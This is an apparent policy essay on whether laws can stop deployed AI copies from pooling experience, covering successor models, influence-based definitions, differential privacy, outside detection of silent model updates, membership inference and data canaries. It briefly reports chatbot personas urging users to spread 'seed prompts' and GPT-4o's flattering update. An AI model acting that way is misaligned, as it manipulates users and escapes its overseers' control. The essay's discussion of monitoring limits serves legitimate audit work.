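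Counting hours would close this gap. If one copy's sessions could not overlap, the copy could gather at most 24 hours of experience a day, or 8,760 a year. That is a little over four working years, which is more than any employee gathers in a year but far less than 10,000.

This version burdens agents that divide up their work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. They cite a real model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. A rule could let the helpers report their results but require them to discard anything else they learned. But some results are also lessons. If a helper reports that the neighbour's router still has its default password, the assistant can use that result immediately and also try default passwords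 on other routers later.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp" to establish who is liable when an AI agent does harm. An A-corp is a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, with its own property and a digital certificate for each official action. A court would know whose assets to seize. But the A-corp would not help enforce a ban on pooling, because it can contain any number of copies, and the copies running it would benefit from sharing what they know.

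### Does a rule on copies reach the next model?

Suppose a million copies of a model each work one 40-hour week, and the developer then trains a new model on the logs, which contain 20,000 working years of experience. The developer hasn't broken a rule that only stops running copies from learning from each other, but every copy of the new model starts out with lessons from all the old ones. Human knowledge has grown in much the same way over thousands of years, with each generation teaching the next, but a line of models could go through its generations in months.

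If the rule covers only the current model, a developer can avoid it by calling every update a successor. Cursor's checkpoints, produced every five hours, would count as four or five new models a day. No technical test prevents this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether a continually learning model becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. Philosophy doesn't provide a stricter one. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a list of six coherent ways to think of an AI self: the weights, an instance, the collective, the lineage, a character, or the system built around the model. If the self is the lineage, a successor trained on its predecessor's logs is learning from its own past experience, which counts as solitary learning.

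A company could also pool experience only among the agents it uses internally. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a possible future in which developers use freely learning agents mostly for their own work and release frequent snapshots to the public. Customers' copies would never change while in use, but each new snapshot would contain what the internal agents had learned since the last one.

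If the rule does cover successors, it has to specify which training data are off limits. In principle, training a model to predict a vast, unfiltered sample of its own answers changes nothing, because the model already gives each answer with the probability at which it occurs in the sample. New information has to come from customers' requests, failed tests, corrections, or choices about which attempts to keep. The rule could therefore let developers distil a successor from an older model's answers to questions the developers wrote, but forbid them to use records of customers' work. If the older model had never learned from deployment, its answers to the developers' questions would pass on no deployment experience.

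This rule is fairly clear, but it also forbids training a new model each year on users' chats, which is the ordinary retraining the drafter hoped to allow.

### A definition by influence

The lines based on medium, reach, speed and human selection all describe how experience travels. A rule could describe the result instead: given a copy's own experience, it should behave nearly the same whether or not the other copies had theirs. To make this exact, take one copy and one task, and compare the copy's behaviour in the actual world with its behaviour in a world where the other copies had never worked. The copy complies if, for every task and every set S of possible behaviours,

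| Pr(behaviour in S, given its own and the others' experience) − Pr(behaviour in S, given its own experience alone) | ≤ ε

Here Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) is the permitted influence, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a copy that has learned alone gets the awkward tax form accepted 30% of the time, and one that has also received other copies' lessons succeeds 90% of the time. The influence is at least 0.6, so the second copy breaks the rule for any ε below that. The rule applies whether the method arrived through the weights, a note or a prompt, and regardless of what the developer intended.

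The definition also ignores whether the influence is good. A bug fix that takes every copy from certain failure to certain success has an influence of 1, the highest possible. A legislature would need an exception for repairs, and drafting one would raise the question of purpose again.

Setting ε to 0 would require perfect isolation, which no company could provide, because people and the web carry information between copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports that some chatbot personas have encouraged their users to call them up in new chats and to share "seed prompts" that bring out the same persona for other people. Copies influenced other copies this way, although no developer had built a channel between them. At ε = 0, every shared prompt of this kind would put the provider in breach, and so would a chatbot's advice about a printer if another copy found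 it in a forum.

A small positive ε doesn't solve this, because the definition covers every task. One forum post may take a copy from almost no chance of fixing a certain printer to near certainty, so the post's influence on that task is close to 1. A drafter might average the influence over a fixed list of tasks. If the list has 1,000 tasks and the post affects only one, its average influence is at most 0.001. But a rule based on this average would be just as lenient toward a way around a bank's security checks as toward a tip about printers.

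Alternatively, the rule could count only channels that the provider controls, and ignore what a copy learns from its own user or the open web. Its effect would then depend largely on what "its own experience" means. If the phrase covers everything a copy reads, a shared memory store counts as each copy's own experience and the rule permits it. If it excludes text that the provider has passed on from other copies, the provider might instead publish its copies' notes on a public website and let other copies search for them, so the rule would have to forbid that too.

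For a human bound, one further change is sensible. Pooling that only makes copies more polite does no harm to the bound, so the rule should count gains in ability and nothing else:

average success rate with the others' experience − average success rate without it ≤ ε

The comparison is always with a copy that never received the others' experience, so it captures the combined effect of 144 small updates. A new textbook raises both success rates, and its effect largely cancels out. In the first month, the developer can use the model as it was at release as the isolated copy. After several generations, it would have to train a twin on everything except deployment experience, which might cost almost as much as training the main model, or estimate how such a twin would perform.

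### Why differential privacy does not fit

Computer scientists already have a rigorous way to limit influence, called differential privacy. It guarantees that one person's data barely changes the result of an analysis. In the standard form, which Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, sets out, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set T of possible results,

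Pr[M(D) in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in T]

For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. At ε = 0.01, one person's record can make any result at most about 1% more likely, so a probability of 20% could rise to about 20.2%. Some versions also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. To train a model with this guarantee, a developer limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined change.

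Differential privacy's guarantee protects individuals but is designed to allow general conclusions. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. Differential privacy allows the finding, which may also help Mary quit smoking. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, point out that it also does not necessarily hide a secret that appears in many people's data.

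A ban on pooling is aimed at these general findings. If thousands of copies discover the same way to get a tax form accepted, differential privacy can hide which copies discovered it and still give the method to all the others. Suppose each copy can push the weights by at most one unit, and the noise is typically 100 units. The noise hides one copy's push, but if 10,000 copies push in the same direction, their pushes can total 10,000 units, a hundred times the noise.

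Models can learn under differential privacy. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and protected each problem at ε = 8. The model scored 2.65 percentage points higher on MATH and 3.24 points higher on GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, than a control trained the same way without the reward signal. On MATH, it kept 85% of the gain from ordinary training, and on GSM8K it kept 90%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it kept only 45%.

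Privacy can reduce performance much more than that. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million samples of its training data and found none that the model had memorised. But the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, against 40% for a recent ordinary model of similar size. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private training at ε = 8 cut a small model's accuracy from 79.5% to 48.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. So the noise may considerably limit pooling, at least in small models. A regulator could not rely on that, because the noise matters less as more copies contribute the same lesson.

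Could a stricter ε protect against lessons from large groups too? The guarantee does extend to groups, but it weakens quickly. If one person's data can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, the data of k people can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε), as Vadhan proves and *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) also notes. At ε = 0.01 per user, the bound for a million users together is

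e^(1,000,000 × 0.01) = e^10,000

This number has 4,343 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a rule that lets probabilities grow by such a factor restricts nothing. Even 300 users are enough to make the guarantee nearly worthless. Their bound is e³, or about 20, so a result that had a 5% chance without their data may be certain with it. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves that, for a common method that adds bell-curve noise, the privacy loss on a related measure can grow with the square of the group's size. It also proves that this bound is exact, so the weakening is real and tighter mathematics would not remove it.

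To keep ε at 1 for a million users as a group, the developer would have to set it at 0.000001 for each user. Vadhan notes that differential privacy is no longer useful once ε falls below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, and for a million people 1/n is 0.000001. Around that point the result hardly depends on anyone's data, so the developer would gain little by using it.

A variant called joint differential privacy looks more promising, because it allows solitary learning. Under the definition in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012), one participant's data may have only a small effect on what all the others receive, but there is no limit on how much it affects her own result. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) applies this to machine learning in which each data owner gets her own model. Joint differential privacy is the closest existing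 definition to the influence-based one, but it considers changes to one participant's data at a time, whereas a ban on pooling requires considering what would happen if all the other participants' data were removed at once.

That difference leaves a large gap. *Jointly Private Convex Programming* (2014) describes a simple way to satisfy the joint definition, called the billboard model. The system computes a differentially private signal from everyone's data and posts it for all participants to see, and each participant combines it with her own data. A developer could do the same, using a weight update trained with differential privacy as the posted signal and each user's memory as the participant's own data. This would fully comply, even though every copy would learn from all the others.

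### Precision and fit

Rules based on reach or speed are precise enough for a statute, once it defines a tenant and a waiting period. Differential privacy is even more precise. But all three still allow a model to learn from thousands of copies. A reach rule allows this within a tenant, a speed rule allows it after a delay, and differential privacy allows it when the lesson is a general finding. Rules based on purpose or ability are closer to what supporters of a ban care about, but a company can redescribe its purpose, and a limit on ability alone also counts gains unrelated to pooling.

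The influence-based definition, restricted to gains in ability and to channels under the provider's control, comes closest to being both precise and suited to a human bound. To make it precise, a legislature would have to decide, more or less arbitrarily, what one copy is, which tasks count, what the isolated copy may learn from, and how large ε should be. If the definition covers every task, outside tests can reveal a violation but can never prove that there is none. Kifer and colleagues describe the same problem for differential privacy, whose guarantee must hold for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. Averaging over a fixed list of tasks makes the influence measurable but misses any effect on tasks outside the list.

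Even with all of this settled, the definition forbids the yearly model if it has learned enough from users' chats. Better drafting would not change that, because retraining on deployment experience is a slow form of pooling. A legislature could exempt such retraining and accept that copies will learn from each other once a year, or forbid it and outlaw a common way of improving models.

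## Can an outsider tell that a deployed model has changed?

Any rule about weights depends on someone noticing when a company changes them. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so they can only send the model text and compare its answers with earlier ones. Change detection means using these comparisons to test whether the system behind an interface is still the same.

An outsider cannot rely on the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use dated or numbered names, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model in service is the one its safety documents describe. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Some OpenAI answers come with a code that should identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis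 (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months and found between 37 and 223 different ones for each of six model names, including names with a fixed date. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means, so a new one could indicate new weights or just another machine.

### Testing the claim that nothing has changed

A model can answer the same question differently twice in a row, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The outsider needs a hypothesis test. She assumes that the system is the same on two dates, collects a sample of answers on each, and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one she sees. If the p-value is below a threshold she set in advance, such as 0.1%, she rejects the assumption and raises an alarm.

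A p-value above the threshold does not show that the system is unchanged, because the tester's samples may be too small to reveal a slight change. The test can therefore provide evidence against a company's claim that its model is frozen, but it cannot confirm the claim.

### Log-probability tracking

Such tests used to be too expensive to run often. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made them cheap by using more of what a model computes. Before it writes a token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the highest 5 to 20 of these as logarithms, called log-probabilities. A probability of 30%, for example, has a log-probability of about −1.20. The test works like this:

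1. Send the model a one-letter prompt, "x", ask for a single token, and record the log-probabilities.
2. Repeat this several times (ten in the laboratory experiments) and average the log-probability of each token.
3. Do the same on a later date.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of averages are.
5. Pool the samples from both dates, deal them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.

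The repeats are necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model. A server processes many customers' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different chips. The distance in step 4 is the test statistic:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

Here a₁ is the average log-probability of the first token on the first date, b₁ is its average on the second date, and n is the number of different tokens in the samples. If a token is missing from one sample, the auditor gives it the lowest log-probability in that sample. The p-value is the share of random deals in which S is at least as large as it was for the real dates.

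Suppose three tokens average −1.20, −2.00 and −2.90 on Monday, and −1.26, −1.91 and −2.93 on Friday. The differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so S is 0.06. If only 4 of 10,000 random deals give an S of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.0004, and an auditor with a threshold of 0.001 raises an alarm.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the test can detect. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered variants of each, 290 in all. They trained some variants further, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The further training used real conversations between users and GPT-4, so the benchmark is unusually relevant to a ban on pooling.

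The table compares log-probability tracking with two other tests. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost is for one hourly test of one endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model), at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Test | What the auditor compares | AUC | Cost per year |
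|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Given the margin of error on the first two AUCs, the quiz might be as accurate as log-probability tracking, but it costs over 2,000 times as much. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest changes. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which in TinyChange means training on one conversation.

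It did worse on low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little such training changes the model. In one small model, 256 low-rank steps changed the weights about as much as a single ordinary step. Training an adapter until it had learned something useful would probably change the model much more, so the weakness matters most for very slight updates.

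### Four months of live monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They suspected 37 changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

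The live monitoring was far less sensitive than the laboratory test and would hardly have detected the lightest training in TinyChange. Chauvin and colleagues had no way to know when a model had changed, so they compared each day with the next and counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. S measures logarithms, so a value of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

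Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. The companies that host such models mostly did not develop them and have little reason to train them on customers' work. Most of these changes therefore probably came from hardware, software or settings rather than from learning.

### Questions with two tied answers

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the best answer.

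A tiny change to a model can noticeably change its output on a border input, where the top tokens have nearly equal scores. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice between tokens. Near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose "yes" and "no" are exactly tied, so the model picks each half the time at any temperature. Then an update raises the score of "yes" by 0.05. At temperature 1, its share rises from 50% to about 51%, and an auditor would need many thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, its share rises to over 99%, and a few samples are enough. But if "yes" had been a full point ahead before the update, the model at temperature 0.01 would have said "yes" practically every time both before and after.

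Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this. When two tokens compete, their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how easily the best possible test can detect a small change, reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (d / τ)²

Here p is the probability of the first token, τ (tau) is the temperature, and d is how strongly the change in the weights moves the gap between the two tokens' scores. If the tokens are tied, p is ½ and p(1 − p) is ¼ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as τ approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues call this sharp divide a phase transition. It holds for almost every change to the weights, and the auditor does not need to know the weights.

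Exact ties between a model's top scores should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores and server noise can change which of two close scores is higher, so in practice border inputs are easy to find. The auditor sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. She then sends each kept prompt 50 times to establish a baseline. For a later check, she needs to send only five of these prompts, three times each.

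B3IT, which uses only a model's answers, reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year on an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models. The best other method that used only answers reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. For models changed by one step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One of these matches an announcement by the host Together AI on 29 January that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The trial counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days afterwards. That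 rule suits a model that is replaced once, but not one that learns every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did.

### Nine false alarms a year

Cheap tests allow frequent checks, and frequent checks produce false alarms. An hourly test runs 24 × 365 = 8,760 times a year. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a model that never changes will still set off

8,760 × 0.001 ≈ 9 alarms a year.

False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor who watches many models. Monitoring of the 189 endpoints totals 42.8 years. Hourly tests with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 375 false alarms in that time, compared with 37 suspected changes. Even if all 37 were real and the test caught every one, about ten out of eleven alarms would have been false. A much stricter threshold avoids this but misses smaller changes.

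The auditor can instead repeat the test with fresh samples after each alarm. If the two results are independent, an unchanged model fails both once in a million attempts, or once every 114 years of hourly testing. The results are often not independent, because a server problem that caused the first alarm may still be there an hour later.

An outsider can also let evidence build up over time. Continuous monitoring aims to limit false alarms while still detecting real changes quickly (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that sends 800 short requests in each round, compares the answers with a fixed baseline, and adds up the evidence from successive rounds. It raised an alarm in the next round when they replaced a model in a trial, but took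 18 rounds when they only lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A fixed baseline is also better for detecting gradual learning, because small updates add up over weeks even if no single day looks unusual.

### What an alarm proves

Suppose a company declares that its model's weights will stay frozen from January to July. In March an auditor's test detects a change, and she gets the same result when she repeats it. She has good evidence that something in the system has changed, and she can reasonably ask the company to explain. But the company may truthfully reply that the weights are the same and that the result changed because the model now runs on new chips.

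In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In their trials, running the same model on different software also set off an alarm. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra had seemed to show a new change, while the same model was perfectly stable at Moonshot, its developer. If DeepInfra had been subject to a ban, its ordinary operations would have looked like constant learning.

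In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by asking each to make simple choices, such as picking a number. Models have different favourites, so 250 requests were usually enough to tell any two apart. These requests cost less than five cents for the four models the researchers priced. But an unchanged model could also fail the test if it were given new settings or a new system prompt. Miao and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a different model from the same model with added search or tools.

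An auditor might try to make her test ignore harmless changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that generates answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and raises an alarm only if a provider's answers are more unusual than any of those settings would explain. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit. The test was designed to catch providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. When one request in ten went to another model, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The test never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the same model. Two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same settings, detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison. An update that teaches a model a few tricks from other copies' work may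 change its answers even less than these substitutions did. The auditor also needs the model's weights to generate the comparison answers, so she could not use the test on most of the models a ban would target.

Even when a change comes from learning, outsiders cannot tell that from the model's answers alone. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed, without any statistics, that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable, although its name was the same. OpenAI reversed the update within four days and said that its training had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. This was apparently cross-copy learning, but users learned the cause only because OpenAI told them. To confirm it independently, an auditor would have to trace the update to its data or inspect the company's records.

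Change detection is therefore most useful under a rule that weights must stay fixed between announced releases. If a company openly updates its model several times a day, an auditor learns nothing new from an alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside tests cannot prove a model is still the same if the company is determined to conceal a change.

### Learning that the tests may miss

An auditor can test only the version she can reach. Companies collect much of their deployment experience through chatbots, but the tests above use the interface for programmers. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies offering both discloses which dated version its chatbot uses. The terms of service of six of the nine companies in their sample forbid benchmarking or could be read that way, so an auditor might need legal protection before testing.

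Lessons in a memory store are even harder to detect. If a provider adds a lesson to every copy's system prompt, the output probabilities after the prompt "x" will probably shift. But nothing in "x" would lead a copy to open a skill file, and an outsider has no access to a customer's memory store. An outsider who sent "x" to the Claude model behind Harvey's legal agents before and after the agents learned from their notes would have had no reason to expect a difference.

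## Can an auditor show whose experience a model learned from?

Suppose a model gets better at processing insurance claims, and an insurer that uses it suspects that it learned from the insurer's sessions. Change detection may show that the system has changed, but not what data the model's provider trained it on. The insurer needs evidence that connects the change to its own records. The standard tool is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a developer used given data to train a model. Researchers call the records in the training data members and all others non-members.

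### Why familiar text is less surprising

Training on a text raises the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in it. The usual measure of a model's surprise at a text is its loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_n) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token before seeing it, p₂ is the same for the second, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, its loss is 1.54. If training raises these to 60%, 40% and 30%, the loss falls to 0.88.

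A low loss on a record is weak evidence that a model was trained on it, because any model can easily predict a standard confidentiality clause. A careful auditor therefore compares the loss with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on the record. In the strongest tests, she trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and works out which group the suspect model resembles.

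As with change detection, researchers usually score these tests by AUC, which here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. For accusations, a stricter and more useful measure is the share of members the test identifies while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in a thousand.

### Early doubts and stronger tests

Some early studies of large language models reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they often used texts written after the model's training as non-members, so a test could succeed by recognising newer topics. In controlled comparisons, the tests often did little better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) was the main early source of these doubts. The tests may have been too weak, since few researchers could afford reference models. The task may also be inherently hard, because training sets are enormous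 and members closely resemble non-members, as *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test the two explanations and found that both were partly right. With 128 reference models per test, the attacks clearly beat guessing, but when a model had trained in the usual way, seeing each text once, the AUC never reached 0.7. For one model, a regulator who acted on the 1,000 texts rated most likely to be training data would have been wrong about 287 of them.

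Training on the same data repeatedly made it easier to detect, with the AUC for one model rising from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Texts that the model saw late in training were also easier to detect, which is encouraging for audits of deployment experience, since a model learns from that last.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) got stronger results in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* by training the suspect model further. They gave it the beginning of each text and rewarded it for reproducing the rest. Texts from its original training data (members) were easier to reconstruct than other texts (non-members). The AUC reached 0.984 for a model trained only on another model's reasoning. It was 0.859 for competition problems mixed into a larger training set, but the members there came from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so the dates may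 have helped. It was 0.705 for a different set of problems, split randomly into members and non-members.

The case closest to deployment experience is real conversations between users and a chatbot, which the developers of the open model Tulu 3 had trained it on. On these conversations, the test's AUC was only 0.656. An auditor also needs the model's weights to run the test, so the insurer could not use it on a model it only rents.

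### When a model learns from its own attempts

A model that learns on the job often has no text to memorise. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer supplies the problem and a program that checks the answers and sets the reward, and the model writes everything else. Cursor trained Composer on live work in a similar way, except that the rewards came partly from customers' reactions.

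Ordinary membership tests, which check whether a model was trained on particular data, fail when the model learned from its own experience through reinforcement learning. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 64 mathematics problems in two ways. After two passes of training on the written solutions, a loss-based test separated these problems from 64 others with an AUC of 0.908. After reinforcement learning with a similar amount of exposure, the AUC was 0.494, no better than guessing. Yet the model's success rate had risen from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had practised and fallen from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others.

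Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, built a test from such changes in behaviour. Their auditor needs four things:

- the trained model's weights, or at least its token probabilities
- the checkpoint from just before the reinforcement learning, or a close equivalent
- a program that can check answers
- examples of known members and non-members, with which to calibrate the test

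She has both checkpoints attempt each problem eight times and compares their success rates. She also measures how far training has shifted the probabilities of the tokens in the later model's answers. For one token, the main measure of this shift is

r − 1 − log r

where r is the token's probability before training divided by its probability afterwards. If nothing changed, r is 1 and the measure is 0. If training doubled the probability, r is ½ and the measure is about 0.19. A small statistical model then combines the averages into one score per problem.

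Liu and colleagues tested this on models with 3 and 7 billion weights, trained with two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while none of the older methods they adapted exceeded 0.65. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test caught 7% to 15% of members, while the older methods caught at most 1.6%. These catch rates are rough, because the roughly 500 problems in the comparison are too few to measure such a low false-alarm rate well.

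The result depended heavily on whether the model had learned anything from a problem, as these AUCs show:

| Problems | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after training | 0.551 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.687 | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| All others | 0.765 | 0.912 | 0.877 | 0.937 |

If the model already solved a problem every time, more practice on it taught the model almost nothing and left almost no trace. This matters little for a ban on pooling, because such practice would not have made the copies more capable.

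A detector calibrated on one size of model worked reasonably well on the other size when the training algorithm was the same, but much less well when the algorithm differed. The test also worked on geometry problems with pictures (AUC roughly 0.7) and, outside mathematics, on using software tools (about 0.70) and following detailed instructions (about 0.71). Results were mixed when the auditor had only the model's text and had to estimate the token probabilities with substitute models. With substitutes trained by GRPO, the test caught less than 1% of members at the strict false-alarm rate.

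Liu and colleagues' models also had far more practice on each problem than a copy gets from a typical customer. They went through the problems 60 times, making 16 attempts at each one per pass, or 960 attempts per problem. A programmer usually asks for a particular bug fix only once, so an auditor should expect a much weaker signal from work for customers.

### Testing a whole dataset at once

Dataset inference tests a whole collection of records, so the insurer does not have to prove that the model learned from any particular session. Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose members score higher than non-members by only a fifth of a standard deviation. For a single record, this gives an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. But if the auditor compares 1,000 members with 1,000 non-members, and the records are independent, the difference between the averages is about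 4.5 times its standard error. Chance would produce a difference that large only a few times in a million.

Finding 1,000 suitable non-members is difficult. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that they must come from the same distribution as the suspect data and be known to be absent from training. An author may have unpublished drafts that qualify. The insurer cannot set aside some of its sessions, because the provider's copies took part in all of them. It would have to handle a random selection of claims without the provider's model. The same paper proposes generating artificial non-members instead and correcting for the differences between real and artificial text.

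Most dataset tests also need probabilities from the suspect model. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, avoid this by training two sets of their own models, one with the dataset and one without, and checking which set's answers are closer to the suspect's. In *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), the auditor instead fine-tunes the suspect model on the dataset. The model's answers shift more if it has trained on the data before. This works only if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.

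### Marking the data in advance

A data owner who expects misuse can mark her documents before anyone trains on them. In one form of data watermark, a language model rewords the documents using a secret key. At each position, the key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary the rewording favours. The text still reads normally, but a model trained on it picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. The owner then measures this preference under her own key and under many random keys. If her key ranks r-th among M keys, the p-value is r/M, so third place among a million gives 0.000003.

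*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) compares watermarks with loss-based dataset tests on a model with 1.7 billion weights. When the model had seen the documents often, both methods worked perfectly. At the lowest exposure, the watermark's AUC was 0.57, while the loss-based tests reached at least 0.97. In longer runs of about 10 billion tokens, a single pass over the watermarked documents left no clear watermark, but the loss-based tests still worked almost perfectly. The watermark's advantage is that it yields a p-value without reference models or a set of documents the model was not trained on.

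One of the keys also tended to score higher than another on models that had never seen marked text. An owner who kept using such a key could make false accusations more often than the p-values imply.

A watermark can also consist of made-up facts, which an auditor can test for using only the model's answers. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They wrote 1,000 different documents about it, mixed them into 100 million tokens of ordinary text, and trained a finished model with 7 billion weights on the mixture. After further training on trivia questions, the model gave the right country or ingredient in 76.5% of its answers, far more often than chance.

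Invented facts are also hard to remove. Cui and colleagues tried two standard filters for duplicate text and one designed to find watermarks. At least one filter caught the random strings and the repeated passages that earlier methods use, but the varied documents about the pie passed all three. The main drawback is the number of documents required. Small models trained on 100 million tokens needed about 256 before the fact became reliably detectable, and the signal weakened as the rest of the training data grew.

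### A canary audit for pooling

With a few changes, this method could test whether experience passes between tenants. The planted facts would serve as canaries, since each exists in only one place and should stay there. An audit could work like this:

1. The auditor invents 30 things, such as a supplier, a form or a recipe. For each, she lists 20 equally plausible answers to one question about it, for example 20 countries where the supplier might be based.
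2. She draws one answer from each list at random and records her choices where the provider can't see them.
3. A cooperating customer, tenant A, works these facts into its sessions many times and in different words, and publishes none of them.
4. The auditor opens an account as tenant B. She gives copies there each question with its 20 options in shuffled order, and has them rank the options by plausibility.
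5. She counts a hit whenever the planted answer comes first.

Without a transfer, each canary has a 1 in 20 chance of a hit, so she should expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 hits. The probability of exactly k hits is

P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(30 − k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k canaries out of 30. The probabilities for zero to five hits add up to 99.7%, so six or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

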